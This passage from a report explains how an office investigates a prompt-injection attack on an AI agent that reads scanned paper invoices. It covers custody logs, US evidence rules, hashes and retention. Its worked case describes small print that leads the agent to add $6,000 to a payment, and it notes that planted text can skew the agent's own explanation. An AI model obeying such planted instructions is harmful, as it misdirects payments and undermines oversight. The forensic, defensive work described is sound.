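An outsider with one valuable target may also choose paper. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs victims who are worth far more than average, and must be able to recognise them. A construction company that pays large invoices and advertises for staff to run a particular AI system might qualify. A letter costs little compared with such a payment, and it avoids email filters. The attacker still has to get past any checks the company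 makes on large payments.

Some offices leave attackers no choice but paper. If a vendor insists on checks and an agent reads them, an attacker who wants to reach the agent through those checks has to write on one. Attackers also don't always want money. The Connecticut plaintiff, who can now file only on paper, wanted to win a case, so postage would hardly be a deterrent.

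## What records prove what the page said and what the agent did?

To prove what a page said and what an agent did with it, an office needs a chain of custody for the paper and a log from the software. The chain of custody records who held the paper, when, and what they did to it. An office that keeps only the entry in its accounts can prove that it paid an invoice, but probably not why the agent chose that amount.

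### Custody of the sheet

Police and forensic laboratories give each item a unique number and seal it in a container, and someone signs the seal. Each person who takes the item signs a log with the date, time and reason. An examiner who breaks the seal notes the item's condition, then reseals and signs the container after the examination.

A document's number belongs on its container, because a stamp or sticker on the sheet adds new ink or covers old ink. Staff should write on the container before they put the sheet in, since a pen can press dents into the paper.

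Suppose a sheet left the mailroom at 9:10 and reached the scanner at 2:00, and nobody signed for it in between. Someone could have tampered with it during that gap, though the gap doesn't prove that anyone did. US courts usually admit such evidence and let the jury decide how far to trust it, as the Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). They tend to be stricter about drugs, because bags of white powder are hard to tell apart.

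A witness can often identify an invoice without a full log. UNC School of Government's *Key Concepts*, a guide to North Carolina evidence law, quotes an official commentary on the range of such testimony, from a witness who saw a document signed to one who accounts for an item's custody until trial. But a clerk who recognises an invoice by its letterhead and total may not remember whether it had small print at the foot, so the log is better evidence of a planted instruction than the clerk's memory.

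### What US courts require

To authenticate an item in federal court, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is, under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011).

Meeting even that low standard used to be expensive for electronic records. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of the 2013 court-martial of Bradley (now Chelsea) Manning, where the prosecution wanted to use a web page saved by an internet archive. The judge required the archive's custodian of records to travel from San Francisco to Maryland to testify.

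Two rules that took effect in December 2017 let a written certificate replace that kind of witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results, which could include a log of an agent's tool calls. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification shows that the copy matches the original. In both cases, a qualified person signs the certificate, and the other side gets notice and a chance to object.

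A certificate shows that a record is authentic, but it doesn't show who wrote the contents or whether they are all true. In *United States v. Browne*, a federal appeals court held that Facebook's certificate could confirm which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but did not authenticate what the messages said. The prosecution needed other evidence that the defendant had used the account. A certified log could likewise prove that an agent received a particular sentence at 9:41, but not who put it on the page.

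*Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs* (Elias, Muller and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Rules 1001 to 1004, which deal with originals and copies. To prove a document's contents, a party generally needs the original, which for a posted invoice is the sheet of paper. Courts accept duplicates, such as an accurate scan, unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. Any accurate printout of electronic information counts as an original.

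If the original is gone, a party can use other evidence of its contents, unless that party lost or destroyed the original in bad faith. Shredding invoices on a fixed schedule should therefore usually be safe, but shredding one after the supplier has complained could look like bad faith. The office should also be able to show that it searched for the sheet. According to UNC School of Government's *Other Evidence of Contents [Rule 1004]*, North Carolina courts generally exclude the other evidence if nobody tried to find the original.

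### The stalled rules on AI evidence

The federal rules of evidence have a gap when a non-expert testifies about an AI system's conclusions. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had identified the defendant as the perpetrator. No rule squarely prevents this, although Bellin thinks the existing rules can handle most other AI evidence.

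Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to machine-generated evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

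In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules narrowed proposed Rule 707 from "machine-generated" evidence to products of artificial intelligence but didn't send it forward, according to a report by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. It may never take effect, since officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

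Even if the rule took effect, it probably wouldn't cover a plain log showing that an agent changed a record at 9:42, because the log records an event and contains no opinion. The rule could cover an AI system's analysis of the log that identified the invoice as the cause, if no expert testified about it. Either way, an office can use the draft's explanatory note, which advises judges to look at which records a system keeps, which it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

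The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. A party who calls an item an AI fabrication would first need evidence for that claim. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The draft covers text and images as well as recordings, so it could apply if a supplier accused a customer of fabricating an invoice scan with AI.

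There is little evidence so far that courts need this rule. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge. But that count leaves out fakes that nobody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment. The public learned of the fabrication only when the informant was sentenced for obstructing justice, and nobody has established that AI produced the recording.

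The committee's reporter has suggested eight grounds that could support a challenge under Rule 901(c). According to Brinsa, they include gaps in custody, missing or odd metadata, and a missing native file when a party offers a version derived from it. An office that kept only a compressed copy of a scan, with no record of who had handled the sheet, would give an opponent several of these grounds.

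### What a hash can fix in place

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, whatever the file's size. The scanning software calculates the image file's hash at capture and stores it. Anyone who later has the file can repeat the calculation and compare the results. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and no published method makes it practical to construct a second file with the same hash.

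*The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* explains that a qualified person can certify that the hashes of an original file and a copy match, or that they differ because someone altered the copy. A difference doesn't always mean tampering, because a hash is computed from the file's bytes and saving the same page in another format changes them. The office therefore needs to keep the scanner's original file and hash each version made from it.

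The hash is useful only if someone who can replace the image can't replace the hash too. The office could send each day's hashes to an outside company, or write them to storage that nobody can overwrite. It can also link the entries in a log, so that each hash depends on the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, and $\|$ means that the software joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. If someone deletes or edits entry 50, the stored hashes from that entry onwards no longer match those recalculated from the log. Someone who can rewrite the log could replace all the stored hashes with recalculated ones, or remove the last few entries without causing a mismatch. A copy of the latest hash kept outside the log would expose either change.

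A hash can't show that the image matches the paper. Someone may have swapped the sheet or added a line before it reached the scanner. The scanner can also make mistakes. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox office machines were changing digits in scanned documents, for example from 6 to 8. To save space, the machines stored one copy of shapes that looked alike and reused it. A hash taken after such an error would match the image with the wrong number, and only the paper would show the right one.

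A scan that contains a planted instruction can still have a valid hash, so a valid hash does not mean that a page is safe for an agent to read.

### What the software must record

A paper log stops when the document is scanned, but a planted instruction takes effect later. The table lists the records an office would need to reconstruct what happened after scanning. The list is based on how these systems work and is not an official standard.

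| Record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The envelope, the time of arrival, the item number and who opened it | When the sheet arrived and who could have touched it |
| Scan | The full-resolution file of both sides, the scanner settings and the hash | What the scanner captured |
| Model input | The exact image after resizing or binarization, or the exact OCR text | What the model could have read |
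| Model and prompt | The version that answered, its settings, the whole prompt and the list of tools | Whether a later test repeats the same conditions |
| Output | The full answer, before other software picks out the fields | Whether the error arose in the model or afterwards |
| Tool calls | The time, account, details and result of each call | What the agent read and changed |
| Approval | Who approved the payment and what the screen showed | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |

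Investigators need a record of the model's input as well as the scan, because the two can differ greatly. If the software shrank the page, a line of tiny type may have been illegible to the model. An investigator who had only the original scan could read the line and might wrongly assume that the model could too.

The log should name the model that actually answered, because some services pass certain requests to an older model. A vendor may retire a version before anyone investigates. An office that runs an open model can keep a copy of it, but one that uses a commercial service would have to ask the vendor how long each version will remain available.

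The software surrounding the agent should write the log, using an account that the agent can't access. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute because a planted instruction can influence what the agent says. The log will also contain a copy of the planted instruction, so an AI system that searches the log during an investigation should have no tools that could do harm.

### One invoice from the mailroom to the bank

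Suppose an office receives an invoice for $1,800 on Monday, March 2, and its agent prepares a payment of $7,800. A month later, an employee notices the extra $6,000. The scan clearly shows a total of $1,800, but small print at the foot instructs the software to add an old balance of $6,000.

Although the attacker's line looks like the obvious cause, OCR software could also have turned $1,800 into $7,800 by mistaking the 1 for a 7. The office has these records.

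| Time | What happened | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:05 | A clerk opened the envelope and gave the invoice a number | Receipt log and envelope |
| 9:40 | The scanner captured both sides | Scan and hash |
| 9:41 | OCR turned the image into text for the model | OCR text |
| 9:42 | The model gave $7,800 as the amount | Prompt, model version and output |
| 9:43 | The agent drafted the payment | Tool call |
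| 2:10 | A supervisor approved it from a summary | Approval record |
| Tuesday | The bank paid $7,800 | Bank statement |

The OCR text distinguishes the two explanations. If it contains "7,800", the OCR software misread the total, and the agent probably ignored the line, since adding $6,000 would have made $13,800. If the text contains "1,800" and a legible copy of the line, the OCR software didn't cause the error, and the model either followed the instruction or made its own mistake.

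Without the OCR text, the office could run OCR on the stored scan again. This would help if the office used the same version of the software with the same settings. But if the vendor had since improved the software, a correct reading in April would not show what the old version had produced in March.

To find out whether the model followed the instruction, investigators can rerun the stored input with the tools disconnected. They should do this many times, because the same model can answer differently each time. Suppose the model gives $7,800 in 31 of 100 runs with the line and in none of 100 runs without it. The true rate without the line could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 31%, so the line is very probably the cause. A single run with the line would have had a 69% chance of not reproducing the error.

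The supplier may then say that its invoice had no such line and that someone in the customer's office added it. The clerk opened the envelope 35 minutes before the scan, so this is possible. The office can use the custody log to narrow down who had access to the sheet, and an examiner may be able to tell from the original whether the line was printed with the rest. If the office has shredded the sheet, the scan may still be admissible, but an examiner can't answer most of their questions from it.

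Each missing record would leave a different question open.

| Missing record | What the office might be unable to decide |
|---|---|
| OCR text | Whether the OCR software misread the total or the model changed it |
| Model version and prompt | Whether running the input again is a fair test |
| Tool calls | Whether the agent or a person entered $7,800 |
| Approval record | Whether the supervisor saw the scan or only the wrong total |
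| Custody log and original sheet | Whether the supplier printed the line or someone added it later |

The supplier should return the $6,000 whatever the cause, but the cause affects what the office does next. A misreading calls for better OCR, while a successful planted instruction calls for changes to the agent and perhaps a report to the police. Even if the line came from the supplier but had no effect, the office would have good reason to stop trusting that supplier.

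### Keeping or shredding the originals

The main argument for shredding is that paper takes up space. An office that receives 20,000 sheets a month fills eight 2,500-sheet storage boxes every month. It needs 24 boxes to keep three months of paper and 672 to keep seven years.

Scans are cheaper to keep. A letter-size page scanned in colour at 300 dots per inch has 2,550 × 3,300 pixels and takes up about 25 megabytes uncompressed. Seven years of single-sided pages would take up about 42 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $850 a month by the end of the seven years, and compression that loses no detail would reduce that.

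Privacy is a stronger reason to delete records. Letters and identity documents contain bank details, medical facts and home addresses, and the log would hold another copy of much of this. EU law forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. A log of everything the model read would also attract attackers, so the agent should have no access to it. When the office deletes an image, it can keep the hash to help verify any copy that turns up elsewhere.

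Official digitization rules often allow organizations to destroy the paper. The US National Archives lets federal agencies destroy many paper records after they have digitized them to its standards and checked the results. These rules date from 2019 for temporary records and 2023 for permanent ones. US banks may also destroy original checks after imaging them. Such rules make sense if people need only the information on the page, but a scan good enough for ordinary use can still lack the dents, toner and fibres that a document examiner would want.

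An office could resolve much of this conflict by basing how long it keeps each paper document on risk. The periods below are a proposal, not an existing standard, and any legal requirement takes priority.

| Document | Paper | Scan and software log |
|---|---|---|
| Routine invoice from a known supplier that matches an order | 90 days | As long as the accounting records |
| Invoice from a new supplier, for a large amount or with changed bank details | One year, with the envelope | As long as the accounting records |
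| Identity document | Return it to the holder | The shortest period the law allows, with tight limits on access |
| Any document linked to a dispute, a blocked payment or an unexpected tool call | Sealed, with a custody log, until the matter is closed | Until the matter is closed |

Keeping records for 90 days would cover a typical 30-day payment term and two monthly bank statements, the period when a supplier or an accountant is most likely to notice a wrong payment. That would have been long enough for the $1,800 invoice in the example, but not for an instruction that changed a supplier's record months before the next payment. Records of changed bank details therefore need to be kept longer.

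The software should use fixed rules to decide how long to keep each sheet, because an agent that decides which sheets to shred could be told to shred the evidence. Staff also need to be able to stop a particular sheet from being shredded as soon as anyone questions a payment. To make the sheet easy to find, they could file the paper in the order it was scanned and record the box number next to each scan.
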